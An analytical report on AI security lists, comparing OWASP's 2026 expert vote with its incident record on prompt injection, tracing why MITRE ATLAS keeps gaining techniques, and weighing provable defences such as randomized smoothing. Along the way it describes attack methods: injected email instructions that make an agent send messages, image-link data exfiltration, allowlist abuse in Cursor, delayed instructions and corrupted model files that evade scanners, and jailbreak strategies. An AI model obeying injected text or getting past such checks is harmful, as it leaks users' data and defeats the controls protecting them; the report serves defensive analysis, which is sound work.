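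OWASP gave the vote about 75% of the weight and the incidents about 25%. The project leads didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of people who work on these systems. They thought 25% was enough for the incidents to move an entry when they disagreed sharply with the vote.

Prompt injection came first in the vote but twelfth in the incident record, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), an article by Rock Lambros, who led the 2026 edition with Wilson. If OWASP had simply averaged the two ranks with these weights, prompt injection would have scored

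$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 12 = 3.75 .$$

If OWASP had combined plain ranks, any risk that came third or better on both measures would have beaten prompt injection. Sensitive information disclosure probably placed that high, because it finished second overall and OWASP describes its vote and incident record as closely matched. So OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks. If it averaged scores, prompt injection must have had a large enough lead in the vote to outweigh its poor result in the incidents.

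The expert vote, which carries three-quarters of the weight, was a survey of roughly 29 practitioners, according to RockCyber, but OWASP credits hundreds of experts with developing the edition. Both may be true if most contributors wrote or reviewed text without filling in the survey.

Lambros reports that the survey and the incidents agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.20. This statistic corrects for agreement by luck:

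$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two people each sort risks into three equal tiers. They would agree a third of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.20 would mean that they agreed 47% of the time.

The 90% confidence interval for OWASP's figure runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be moderate or no better than chance. The interval is probably so wide because the comparison covers only a dozen or so categories. Several thousand more incidents would make each category's rank more reliable, but they wouldn't add many categories to compare.

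OWASP drew its 6,639 "incident" records from three databases of software vulnerabilities (CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV) and from AIAAIC, which collects cases of harm involving AI. A vulnerability record describes a flaw that somebody found, often one that nobody has used in an attack. The records therefore mix weaknesses with actual harm, and their proportions depend partly on which databases OWASP chose.

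### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases and the record understates the danger. A rival explanation is that practitioners overrate prompt injection because it is the best-known attack on language models and they have worried about it for years. Lambros offers a third explanation, that the databases are bad at recording this kind of problem.

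The number of prompt injections on record can be written as

$$R = A \times s \times r \times \ell ,$$

where $A$ is the number of attempts, $s$ the share that succeed, $r$ the share of successes that someone notices and reports, and $\ell$ the share of reports that end up under "prompt injection". OWASP's explanation is mainly a small $s$, the rival reading is a small $A$ or little harm per success, and Lambros's is a small $r$ or $\ell$. A low count alone can't distinguish between them. For example, 10,000 attempts with a 1% success rate and 200 attempts with a 50% success rate both produce 100 successful attacks. If success without defences would be 50% in both cases, removing the defences in the first case would produce 5,000 successes. In the second case it would change nothing.

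The defence effect is plausible for companies with skilled security teams, but it fits poorly with other evidence. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested did little to stop adaptive attacks. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If defences keep successful attacks rare, it is probably because they limit what a fooled model can do, or because few attackers try as hard as the researchers did. The defence effect also explains less about vulnerability databases than about records of harm, since researchers can report flaws that no criminal has used.

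There is good evidence that such flaws are common. In August 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published one report a day on prompt-injection problems in AI products. By mid-month he had covered ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and several others (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). These reports make it hard to dismiss prompt injection as hypothetical, but they don't show how often criminals exploit the flaws, which is where the rival reading differs.

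Lambros's explanation has the most direct support. A CVE record usually describes a flaw in particular versions of a particular product. In a prompt injection, the model works as designed but acts on untrusted text, so there may be no faulty version to name and no patch to issue. The victim may also not notice the attack. RockCyber points out that a model following a planted instruction produces fluent, confident answers, while most monitoring looks for errors and crashes.

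Labeling could also hide many cases of prompt injection. Suppose an injected instruction makes a support chatbot send one customer's records to another. This incident is prompt injection if classified by cause, sensitive information disclosure if classified by outcome, and excessive agency if classified by what the chatbot was allowed to do. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record only one label, they may have counted many prompt injections under other entries. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten agentic categories, which suggests that it often causes failures listed under other names.

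Better data could tell the three explanations apart:

| What to measure | If defences suppress attacks | If the risk is overrated | If the records miss attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per deployed system | Many | Few | Many |
| Serious harm where defences are weak | Frequent | Rare | Frequent |
| Injections found by reinvestigating other incidents | Few | Few | Many |

Companies that run chatbots and agents could supply the first two measurements from their own logs, provided the sample included firms with weak defences. OWASP or an outside group could make the third by tracing a random sample of the 6,639 records to their causes, although reports with little detail would limit this.

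Compulsory reporting may help too. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours since 11 September 2026. However, the law covers products and not how customers deploy agents, so an injection that caused harm only because a company had given its agent too many permissions might still go unreported.

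Until someone collects such data, twelfth place is weak evidence that the risk is small, and the defence effect is a reasonable guess that OWASP hasn't demonstrated. Prompt injection could also be both undercounted and less harmful than first place suggests.

Lambros advises companies to spend first where the vote and the incidents agree, because he treats the two as independent evidence. They aren't fully independent, since practitioners read about the incidents before they vote. He also says a company's data on its own exposure should count for more than any published ranking, which seems sound.

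### Misinformation in the incident record

By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident record, and the incidents helped move it from ninth to seventh. Misinformation is largely a natural failure, in which the model makes something up or leaves something out.

Invicti suggests that voters were still thinking of chatbots whose users believe a wrong answer. In newer systems, the answer may go straight to another program. If a coding assistant reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist, an on-call engineer might spend three hours looking for it, and an agent with permission to change the code might "fix" it and break something that worked.

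The choice of databases may have exaggerated misinformation's lead. Invented legal citations and false accusations are visible to the public and easy to record in a collection of AI harms. Vulnerability databases omit most of these cases, but they also omit many prompt injections, which may not cause equally visible harm.

There is still good reason to give the incident record more weight for misinformation than for prompt injection, because a model doesn't change the facts it invents to get past a fact-checker. OWASP gives incidents a fixed 25% weight for both. A better method might give them more weight for mainly natural failures and less for attacks, although entries that mix the two would be hard to place. Unbounded consumption, for instance, covers both an attacker who triggers heavy computation and an agent that gets stuck in a loop.

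### Designing for a model that will be fooled

In the 2026 edition, OWASP mainly advises developers to build the system around the model so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled, and to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". Help Net Security describes this advice as common to all ten entries.

The advice reflects a changed view of prompt injection. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when OWASP started the list, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can largely prevent this by sending their own commands and the user's text to the database separately. Language models have no such separation, because they receive instructions and documents as one stream of tokens. Wilson now considers prompt injection unavoidable. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains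 Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that OWASP's Ariel Fogel likewise called it an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June.

Citadelo's example is a tool that summarises a user's email and only needs to read that user's messages. If it can also send messages, a malicious email could instruct it to do so. If it runs with its own broad permissions instead of the user's, the attacker could send messages as anyone in the company. And if it doesn't ask for confirmation, nobody has a chance to stop the messages. Removing the ability to send prevents all of this, even though the malicious email still manipulates the model.

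Two rules of thumb generalise the example. Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world the "lethal trifecta", because one injected instruction can then make an agent leak the data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent have any two of the three without human approval. The email tool already has the first two, since it reads private messages and anyone can write to its user, so it must not have a way to communicate with the outside world. Developers can overlook ways for data to get out. If the mail program automatically loads images in the summary, an image link can carry data to an attacker even though the tool can't send email.

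Wilson's recommendations are similar, according to Constantin. He would give agents read-only tools, run each request with the user's own limited permissions, check the model's requests before they reach other systems, and require human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. He is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, so he has a commercial interest in how firms approach these risks. But the case for limited permissions doesn't depend on his word, and it holds wherever prompt injection ranks, because the same limits contain the damage when a model makes a mistake without being attacked.

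Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, accepts the principle but dislikes how companies may apply it. He told ReversingLabs that they will add approval steps and filters, even though an agent behaves differently each time it runs and nobody can inspect its behaviour in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system correct itself, which requires giving the agent more freedom. He is right that nobody can approve every behaviour beforehand, but limiting permissions doesn't require that. An agent that can read only one customer's record can't leak the whole database, whatever it does. Fast correction is also little help after an agent has sent confidential data to a stranger.

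Attackers can also study permissions, which is a stronger reason for caution. Coding agents often have an allowlist of commands they may run without asking. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment so that harmless commands on the list, such as one that shows a project's versions, ran the attacker's code. The allowlist made the attack easier because Cursor had approved those commands in advance.

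## Do the lists grow because attackers adapt, or for other reasons?

The number of techniques in ATLAS has more than tripled since 2021, and OWASP now publishes two lists for language-model applications and agents instead of one. Few of the new entries seem to be responses to defences, so this growth is probably not good evidence that attackers keep security lists from being finished.

### Four causes of a new entry

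A publisher may add an entry because an attacker has found a way around a defence, or because a new technology has created new targets. The publisher may also have made an editorial change, such as splitting one entry into two, or put more effort into collecting reports and so recorded attacks that were already possible.

Only attackers' responses to defences support the claim directly, because the other three causes also lengthen lists of natural failures. Suppose the hospital buys an AI agent that files X-ray reports. Its worksheet now needs one row for hidden instructions in a referral letter that make the agent send records to a stranger, and another for the agent filing a report under the wrong patient by mistake. The hospital needs both rows because it bought the agent, not because an attacker adapted.

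Editorial changes can lengthen a list, shorten it or leave its length the same. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, has a new technique for publishing poisoned AI artifacts, with sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. These three were apparently separate techniques before. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, still shows the one for models under its old number. Replacing three techniques with one offset the two others added in June, so the total in July was 101, the same as in May. The number of sub-techniques rose from 69 to 77.

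More effort clearly goes into collecting reports now. Cunningham and Dotter say MITRE started its Secure AI project in 2024 so that member companies could help strengthen ATLAS. According to Colter and colleagues, the four techniques added that September came out of the project's research on case studies. Some recent entries describe attacks that are years old. In March 2026, MITRE added a sub-technique for queries that use unusually large amounts of computing power. The entry cites a 2020 paper on "sponge examples", inputs designed to maximise a model's energy use or delay its answer. Another sub-technique added that month, on finding vulnerable chains of function calls in an agent's code, cites a 2023 paper.

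Sorting entries by a single main cause is a simplification, because several causes often contribute to one entry. Zenity, the company that helped develop the entries on agents, says the SesameOp backdoor inspired the "AI Service API" technique. That entry exists because a new kind of service became available, criminals misused it, and analysts published what they found. The criminals may also have chosen the service because its traffic would not look suspicious to network monitoring, in which case the entry is partly the result of attackers adapting to a defence.

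### The fifteen additions of September 2025

MITRE's notes for ATLAS v5.0.0 name all fifteen new techniques and sub-techniques, which makes the release convenient to sort by cause. MITRE doesn't give a cause for each entry, so the sorting here is this report's own.

An entry counts as a response to a defence if MITRE describes a defence and the attack would have little point without it. Otherwise, it counts as editorial if an engineer could find the same cause and a suitable control under another entry. If neither applies, but the attack needs a component that was not in common use when ATLAS began in 2021, the main cause is new technology. Any remaining entry would be an older attack that MITRE had only now recorded.

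| Main cause | Entries | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to a defence | – | 0 |
| New technology | AI Agent Context Poisoning; Modify AI Agent Configuration; Discover AI Agent Configuration; RAG Credential Harvesting; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation; LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | 6 |
| Editorial change | Memory and Thread (under AI Agent Context Poisoning); Embedded Knowledge, Tool Definitions and Activation Triggers (under Discover AI Agent Configuration); Data from AI Services, with its sub-techniques RAG Databases and AI Agent Tools; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | 9 |
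| Greater collecting effort | – | 0 |

The six entries under new technology depend on what agents and their document stores can do. Context poisoning needs a model that remembers earlier conversations or works through long ones, whereas an ordinary image classifier treats each image separately. Two entries concern the settings that determine an agent's instructions and tools. An attacker can read these settings to plan an attack or change them to control the agent. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up documents for a model to use in its answer. If employees have left passwords in those documents, an attacker may be able to get them by asking the model. Exfiltration through tools needs an agent that can send or change something, such as an email or a customer record.

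The sixth is triggered prompt injection, in which an event such as an incoming email starts an agent working. It is the least certain of the six, because an engineer might have found suitable controls under indirect injection.

Seven of the nine editorial entries are sub-techniques of techniques that MITRE added in the same release. The other two overlap with entries from 2023. "LLM Data Leakage" already covered data sources connected to a model, and "Unsecured Credentials" already covered passwords in plain-text files. Storing passwords in a dedicated, protected system would help whether or not the files belonged to an agent.

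Someone else might reasonably give each sub-technique the same cause as its parent. That would move five entries to new technology and make the split eleven to four, but no entry would count as a response to a defence. The closest is Modify AI Agent Configuration, which an attacker can use to switch off a requirement for human approval. But it can also redirect an agent's output or plant instructions, so it would be useful even if no agent had ever needed approval.

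Adaptation could still have played a part that MITRE didn't record. Leaking data through an image link is an older method, which ATLAS has listed since April 2025. If developers blocked such links, attackers would have a reason to use an agent's tools instead, much as the attacker in the ten-mode example moves to the easiest opening left. But tools that can send data were becoming common anyway, and that alone may explain the entry on agent tools.

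Greater effort probably affected when all fifteen appeared and which subjects they covered, though it isn't the main cause of any of them. MITRE developed the release with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. A partner that specialised in medical imaging might have found different gaps.

Zenity also credits new technology for the entries it contributed to the first update of 2026. It argues that agents let adversaries attack the tools, credentials and data that agents use, as well as their decisions. Zenity has a commercial reason to emphasise new dangers from agents, but the entries support its explanation. One of them, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages designed to make an agent click a button or copy harmful code, which would be pointless if agents didn't browse the web. Another covers using an agent's tools to destroy data, and an agent can also delete the wrong files without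 anyone attacking it.

OWASP's additions since 2023 look similar, and its separate agentic list exists mainly because companies started using agents.

### Entries that answer a defence

Other ATLAS releases do contain entries that would make little sense without a defence. The clearest is MITRE's *Corrupt AI Model*, in which an attacker deliberately damages a malicious model file so that a scanner fails to detect it. Defenders scan model files because some formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. In a damaged file, the harmful code may still run on the victim's computer before loading fails. Without a scanner, the attacker would gain nothing from damaging the file, and a model that doesn't load properly might make the victim suspicious.

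This entry also has a real incident behind it. PromptRiskDB's *Corrupt AI Model* links it to a case called "Malicious Models on Hugging Face", after the website where many developers share models, and a related page dates the case to 25 February 2025. MITRE's file dates the entry to 14 April, seven weeks later, and labels the technique as realized. The evidence is weakest on motive, because a file can be damaged by accident. The claim that someone broke it to get past a scanner is a plausible inference.

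Whether the discovery needed its own entry depends on what the engineer had already done. ATLAS has a separate entry for malware in model files, dated five days earlier. An engineer who responded to that entry by refusing all formats that can run code would also be safe from damaged files, but one who relied on a scanner would need to start rejecting files that the scanner can't read completely. The new entry is useful to the second engineer, who would still have to work out this control alone. PromptRiskDB shows no mitigation linked to the technique, and D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, has nothing linked to it either.

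At least four other entries answer a fairly specific defence. The dates are those in MITRE's file.

| Entry | Date | Defence | Attacker's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation | March 2025 | Guardrails and people who look for malicious instructions | Hide or encode the instructions |
| Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | November 2025 | Rules that block certain tools while an agent handles untrusted data | Make the agent act later |
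| AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | March 2026 | Checks on a component before anyone adopts it | Publish a harmless version first |
| AI Service Web Interface | June 2026 | Controls on accounts and on the keys that programs use to access a service | Use the service's public website |

Delayed instructions are almost as clear a case of attackers adapting as damaged model files. The rug pull is more ambiguous, because a harmless first version also attracts more users and therefore more victims. Attackers would benefit from this even if nobody checked new components.

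The web-interface entry could be an example of attackers adapting to a defence. In December 2025, MITRE added the technique inspired by SesameOp, which uses the interface that programs connect to. Defenders can counter it by monitoring accounts and revoking keys. Six months later, MITRE added a version that works through the website and avoids those controls. But MITRE labels the newer technique as demonstrated, not realized, so the people who demonstrated it may have anticipated the defence without any criminal having to get around it.

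MITRE's July file has 28 techniques dated after September 2025. They include every entry in the table except prompt obfuscation, so three of the 28, or about 11%, are fairly clear responses to a defence. The true share could well be higher, since MITRE has no reason to mention a defence every time an attack gets around one. Several of the other 25 also involve avoiding detection, but less specifically. In sandbox evasion, for instance, malware checks whether it is running in an analyst's test environment. This is certainly a response to a defence, but ATT&CK already had an entry for it, so its addition to ATLAS is weak evidence of how attackers are responding to defences for AI.

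Counting entries can also hide adaptation. In the ATLAS entry for jailbreaks, MITRE notes that attackers revise prompts until they work, and that developers keep updating their guardrails as new prompts appear. It names nine common strategies, including role-play, fictional framing and a gradual build-up over several messages. This may be the most active contest between attackers and defenders in ATLAS, yet ATLAS lists it as one technique with no sub-techniques. If MITRE had given each strategy its own entry, ATLAS would be nine entries longer and would seem to support the claim that lists grow because attackers adapt much better.

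### The comparison with ATT&CK

ATT&CK is a useful comparison because attackers were responding to defences on ordinary computer networks long before ATLAS existed. ATT&CK's maintainers have also had more time to record known attacks. MITRE counted 216 techniques in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix, which covers company networks, in October 2025, 222 in its April 2026 release and 227 in its October 2026 release.

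ATLAS's starting count needs correcting before the two rates can be compared. MITRE's notes for September 2025 list 66 techniques, but the correct count is probably 75. The July 2026 file has 73 techniques dated by the end of that September, and two more, for publishing poisoned datasets and models, seem to have existed then and since become sub-techniques. Adding the nine techniques dated between 27 October and 5 November gives 84, which matches the published total for v5.1.0. ATLAS therefore probably gained 26 techniques between September 2025 and May 2026, not 35.

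| Catalogue | Start | End | Net gain | Gain per year at that rate | Yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATT&CK Enterprise | 216 (October 2025) | 227 (October 2026) | 11 | 11 | 5% |
| ATLAS | 75 (September 2025) | 101 (July 2026) | 26 | 31 | 42% |
| ATLAS without additions that refer to an ATT&CK technique | 75 (September 2025) | 91 (July 2026) | 16 | 19 | 26% |

Relative to its size, ATLAS grew about eight times as fast as ATT&CK. Part of the difference comes from ATLAS catching up with ATT&CK. Of the 28 ATLAS techniques dated after September 2025, ten refer to an ATT&CK technique. They include stealing passwords from an operating system and listing the programs running on a computer. Security teams had known about these methods for years, and MITRE added them to ATLAS because attackers can also use them against AI systems. More than a third of the newer techniques were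 therefore already known. The true share is probably higher, because some entries without such a reference also describe attacks that researchers had published earlier.

But a young list catching up cannot be the whole explanation. Let $L$ be the number of techniques on a list, $K$ the number of known techniques that belong on it, and $r$ the share of the backlog that the publisher works through each year. Then the list grows at the rate

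$$\frac{dL}{dt} = r\,(K - L).$$

If $K$ and $r$ stay the same, the list grows more slowly as the backlog shrinks. ATLAS instead grew faster, from about 0.9 techniques a month between June 2021 and September 2025 to 2.6 a month over the following ten months. Either MITRE was working through the backlog faster or the number of known techniques was rising. Both are likely, since MITRE moved to monthly releases with more outside help and companies were starting to use agents. New responses to defences would also raise $K$, so the faster growth is not enough to tell adaptation from new technology.

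ATT&CK probably has a much smaller backlog, so its growth is probably closer to the rate at which new techniques appear. But even the gain of eleven a year is not all due to attackers adapting. MITRE describes some of the October 2026 additions as AI-focused or AI-enabled, which points to new technology as another cause.

Over the same year, MITRE's records for the Enterprise matrix gained a net 58 pieces of software that attackers use, but only eleven techniques and four sub-techniques. Some of that software may not be new, but most of it evidently uses methods that ATT&CK already covered. This fits the retests of machine-learning defences, where attackers found many new instances but few that needed a new entry. Attackers may keep adapting for decades while the list of techniques grows slowly.

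Another possible reason for ATT&CK's slow growth is that its entries are general enough to cover new attacks that ATLAS would list separately. But the Enterprise matrix is still growing, so the comparison doesn't suggest that old security lists eventually stop gaining entries.

Editorial changes also distort ATT&CK's totals. In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which raised the number of Enterprise tactics from 14 to 15 although attackers had no new aim. The mobile matrix gained one technique in a year, and MITRE's October notes mention a restored one, last seen in version 11. In the matrix for industrial control systems, the number of techniques fell from 83 to 78 over the year because MITRE regrouped some as sub-techniques, but the total including the new sub-techniques rose from 83 to 104.

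### A record that would show how much is adaptation

Each technique in MITRE's file has a description, a creation date, a maturity label and some references, but no field for the defence that it gets around. Adding a dated link to that defence would be a large improvement. For Corrupt AI Model, the record might look like this:

| Field | Corrupt AI Model |
| --- | --- |
| Defence it gets around | Scanners for malicious model files |
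| Date when that defence came into use | To be added |
| Earliest known use of the attack | Incident dated 25 February 2025 |
| Would the attack have a point without the defence? | No |
| Entry that it splits, replaces or overlaps with | Overlaps with "Embed Malware" |
| Date of the entry | 14 April 2025 |

An entry would count as adaptation if the defence came first and the attack would have little point without it. Undated entries would go into a separate group. Suppose MITRE added 40 entries in a year, of which 8 met both conditions and 12 were undated. The share due to adaptation would then lie between 20% and 50%. Two people should sort the entries independently, because whether an attack would have a point without the defence is often a matter of opinion.

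The date of the entry can't replace the other dates. Colter and colleagues announced the entries on hallucinated names in September 2024, but MITRE's file dates them to March 2025. The file also dates triggered prompt injection to November 2025, although MITRE's notes list it among the September 2025 additions. Errors of a few weeks or months could easily reverse the apparent order of an attack and a defence.

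D3FEND links attacks to defences through the digital objects that both affect, such as files. These links show which defences might work against an attack, but the question here is which defence the attacker was trying to avoid.

A list of natural failures could serve as a control group. If the same people listed both attacks on agents and accidents involving them over the same period, new technology and greater effort would lengthen both lists. Faster growth in the list of attacks would then be some evidence of adaptation. MITRE may already have material for this, because it has expanded its incident sharing to include reliability and safety as well as attacks. The comparison would be imperfect because a new technology might create more openings for attackers than ways to fail by accident.

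It would therefore help to compare attacks before and after a particular defence is introduced. Suppose one developer blocks an agent's tools while it handles untrusted data and another doesn't. If delayed instructions become common only against the first developer's agent, and only after the change, attackers are very probably responding to the block. If they were common against both agents before the block, the entry would belong under new technology.

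## Can any part of a security list be finished?

A list can keep growing for any of these reasons and still have parts that never need to change again. A list's broad categories tend to change more slowly than the techniques under them. Mathematicians can prove that a few attacks must fail under stated conditions, and engineers can sometimes design a system so that an attack has nothing to act on. There are also proofs that no program can detect every attack of certain kinds, but they give weaker support than they seem to for the claim that lists never end.

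### Sorting attacks by what the attacker wants

ATLAS has had between 12 and 16 tactics since 2021, while its techniques have more than tripled, and OWASP kept all ten of its categories in 2026. Attackers' goals look more stable still. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks, distinguish only four:

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Example |
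| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability breakdown | To disrupt other users' timely access to the system | Inputs that take very long to process |
| Integrity violation | To make the system work against its purpose | A doctored X-ray |
| Privacy compromise | To learn restricted information about the data or the model | Copying a model through queries |
| Misuse enablement | To get around the owner's limits on what the model produces | A jailbreak |

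The first three are familiar from ordinary computer security, and Siva Kumar and colleagues used nearly the same three to label the attacks in their 2019 catalogue. NIST applies only the first three to predictive systems, such as the X-ray classifier, and adds misuse for generative AI.

Such a short list can be useful. The hospital's worksheet covered only misread scans, so it had no row for a competitor copying the classifier. A team working through NIST's goals one at a time would reach privacy and ask what an outsider could learn from the model. That question would probably lead them to model theft, even if none of them had heard of the attack.

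The list of attacker goals is much less help in deciding what to test. The taxonomy's index puts prompt injection under all four goals. A tester who starts from "privacy" still doesn't know whether the danger comes from a customer's question, a retrieved document or poisoned training data, each of which needs different controls. Vassilev and colleagues therefore also sort attacks by the attacker's access and knowledge and by the stage of the model's life cycle. They don't claim the result is exhaustive, and NIST intends to update it as new attacks appear.

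Some divisions are exhaustive by logic. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) divides attacks that cause misclassification into targeted ones, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and untargeted ones, where any wrong answer will do. There is no third kind, because an attacker either cares which wrong answer comes out or doesn't. But the distinction doesn't help someone testing the hospital's classifier, which has only two answers, so the only wrong answer for an abnormal scan is "normal".

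We can make the list of goals exhaustive in the same way. An attack either violates availability or doesn't, and likewise for integrity and privacy, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations. Every possible attack belongs to exactly one of them, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the list is complete only because one combination is "none of the three", which is of little use to a tester.

Without a leftover category, NIST's four goals probably aren't exhaustive. Suppose an attacker floods a chatbot with requests that need a lot of computing, and the hosting company automatically adds machines. Other customers still get prompt and correct answers, nothing leaks, and the chatbot produces nothing forbidden, but its owner receives an enormous bill. This attack doesn't clearly fit any of the goals as NIST words them. NIST could keep the list at four by widening availability to include wasting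 the owner's money, which would be sensible because NIST already lists attacks that waste computing under availability.

Privacy already has a wide meaning in the taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in the field tend to use the word for a model's own secrets as well as for personal data, so stealing a credit-risk model counts as a privacy compromise. For misuse, NIST added a fourth goal instead of widening an existing one. It defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants, which describes a jailbreak quite well, so it could have put jailbreaks there and kept three goals. The index also has a separate heading for supply-chain attacks, which are a way into the system, not a goal.

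The number of categories in a security list can change or stay the same for reasons that have little to do with attackers, so a better test of stability would be to keep the definitions fixed and apply them to new attacks. A publisher could give the old wording to engineers who haven't seen later editions, ask them to classify new attacks with it, and check whether the entries they choose lead to suitable controls. If the engineers keep having to stretch a category's wording, only its name has stayed the same.

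### A proof against small changes

For some attacks, defenders can do more than define a stable category. They can prove that a defence works, and the proof can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the limits it assumes. Testing can't provide this assurance, because the retests of image classifiers showed that a defence can withstand every known attack and still fail against the next one.

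Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a guarantee for a method that works with any image classifier. To classify an image $x$, the method makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier $f$ on all of them and returns the most common answer. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; P\left(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

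where $c$ is a possible answer, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer on noisy copies of the image, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the image smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$. The size of a change is its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

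With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64 .$$

An attacker could use up this allowance by changing one pixel value by about 163 of its 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each. Spreading it evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image would change each value by less than half a level.

The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so an answer that wins 90% of the votes in one must still do fairly well in the other. If there are only two possible answers and the attacker's change has size $\lVert\delta\rVert$, the original answer keeps at least

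$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the votes. A change of size 0.5 could cut its share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. At 0.64 the guaranteed share drops to 50%, and the guarantee ends.

In practice, nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. If 900 out of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the hospital can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least about 0.87. Using that lower figure shrinks the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which more samples can reduce.

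Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. For each radius, they chose the noise level that worked best.

| Radius of the guarantee | Correct and guaranteed | Correct when nobody attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Better attacks could lower the accuracies in the retests, but apart from sampling error, no attack within the radius can push this classifier's accuracy below 49%. But even at the smallest radius, the classifier gets a third of the photographs wrong with no attacker present, and a guarantee for a larger radius covers far fewer of them.

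Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can enlarge the guarantee without knowing more about the original classifier. For any change bigger than $R$, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that uses different kinds of noise to cover regions of other shapes. Some researchers have also proved further limits on the method.

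### Attackers who ignore the limit

The guarantee applies to an attacker who slightly changes a genuine image. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers had to make changes nobody could notice, and didn't find a compelling one.

Researchers often justified limiting attackers to small changes with the example of a stop sign that someone alters subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it. But an attacker could just knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. In another example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match wants to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small.

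The limit also excludes some changes that a person would barely notice. If an attacker shifts a photograph sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, but in most photographs many pixel values change, so the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is large.

Suppose a radiologist at the hospital also glances at each scan. The attacker now needs an image that looks like a real X-ray, but it doesn't have to resemble the original, which the radiologist has never seen. A healthy patient's scan would work. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attacks where the image must resemble the original from attacks where it only has to look real, and the proof helps only with the first kind.

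Randomized smoothing can still be worth having. It removes an option that an attacker may have preferred, and for each certified image the hospital knows exactly which attacks the certificate rules out. The hospital can lower its rating for faint noise, but it still needs to consider shifted, cropped and substituted scans.

Differential privacy offers a similar guarantee against membership inference, where an attacker tries to find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. It uses randomness to limit how much any one record can affect the result. If $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one record, and $M$ is the training method, then for every set $S$ of possible results

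$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\epsilon} \, P(M(D') \in S).$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives more privacy. An attacker who starts with even odds can guess correctly with probability at most $e^{\epsilon}/(1+e^{\epsilon})$, which is 73% for $\epsilon = 1$. But small values reduce a model's accuracy, so organisations often use large ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, which used $\epsilon = 19.61$. At that value the bound is practically 100%, though the real leakage may be much lower. They also point out that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model theft, because it protects the training data and not the model.

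### A design that keeps instructions away from the planner

Prompt injection is harder to describe in numbers than a change to an image, so it is harder to prove anything about which texts will fool a model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids the need for such a proof. A model can still be fooled, but that model can't decide what the agent does.

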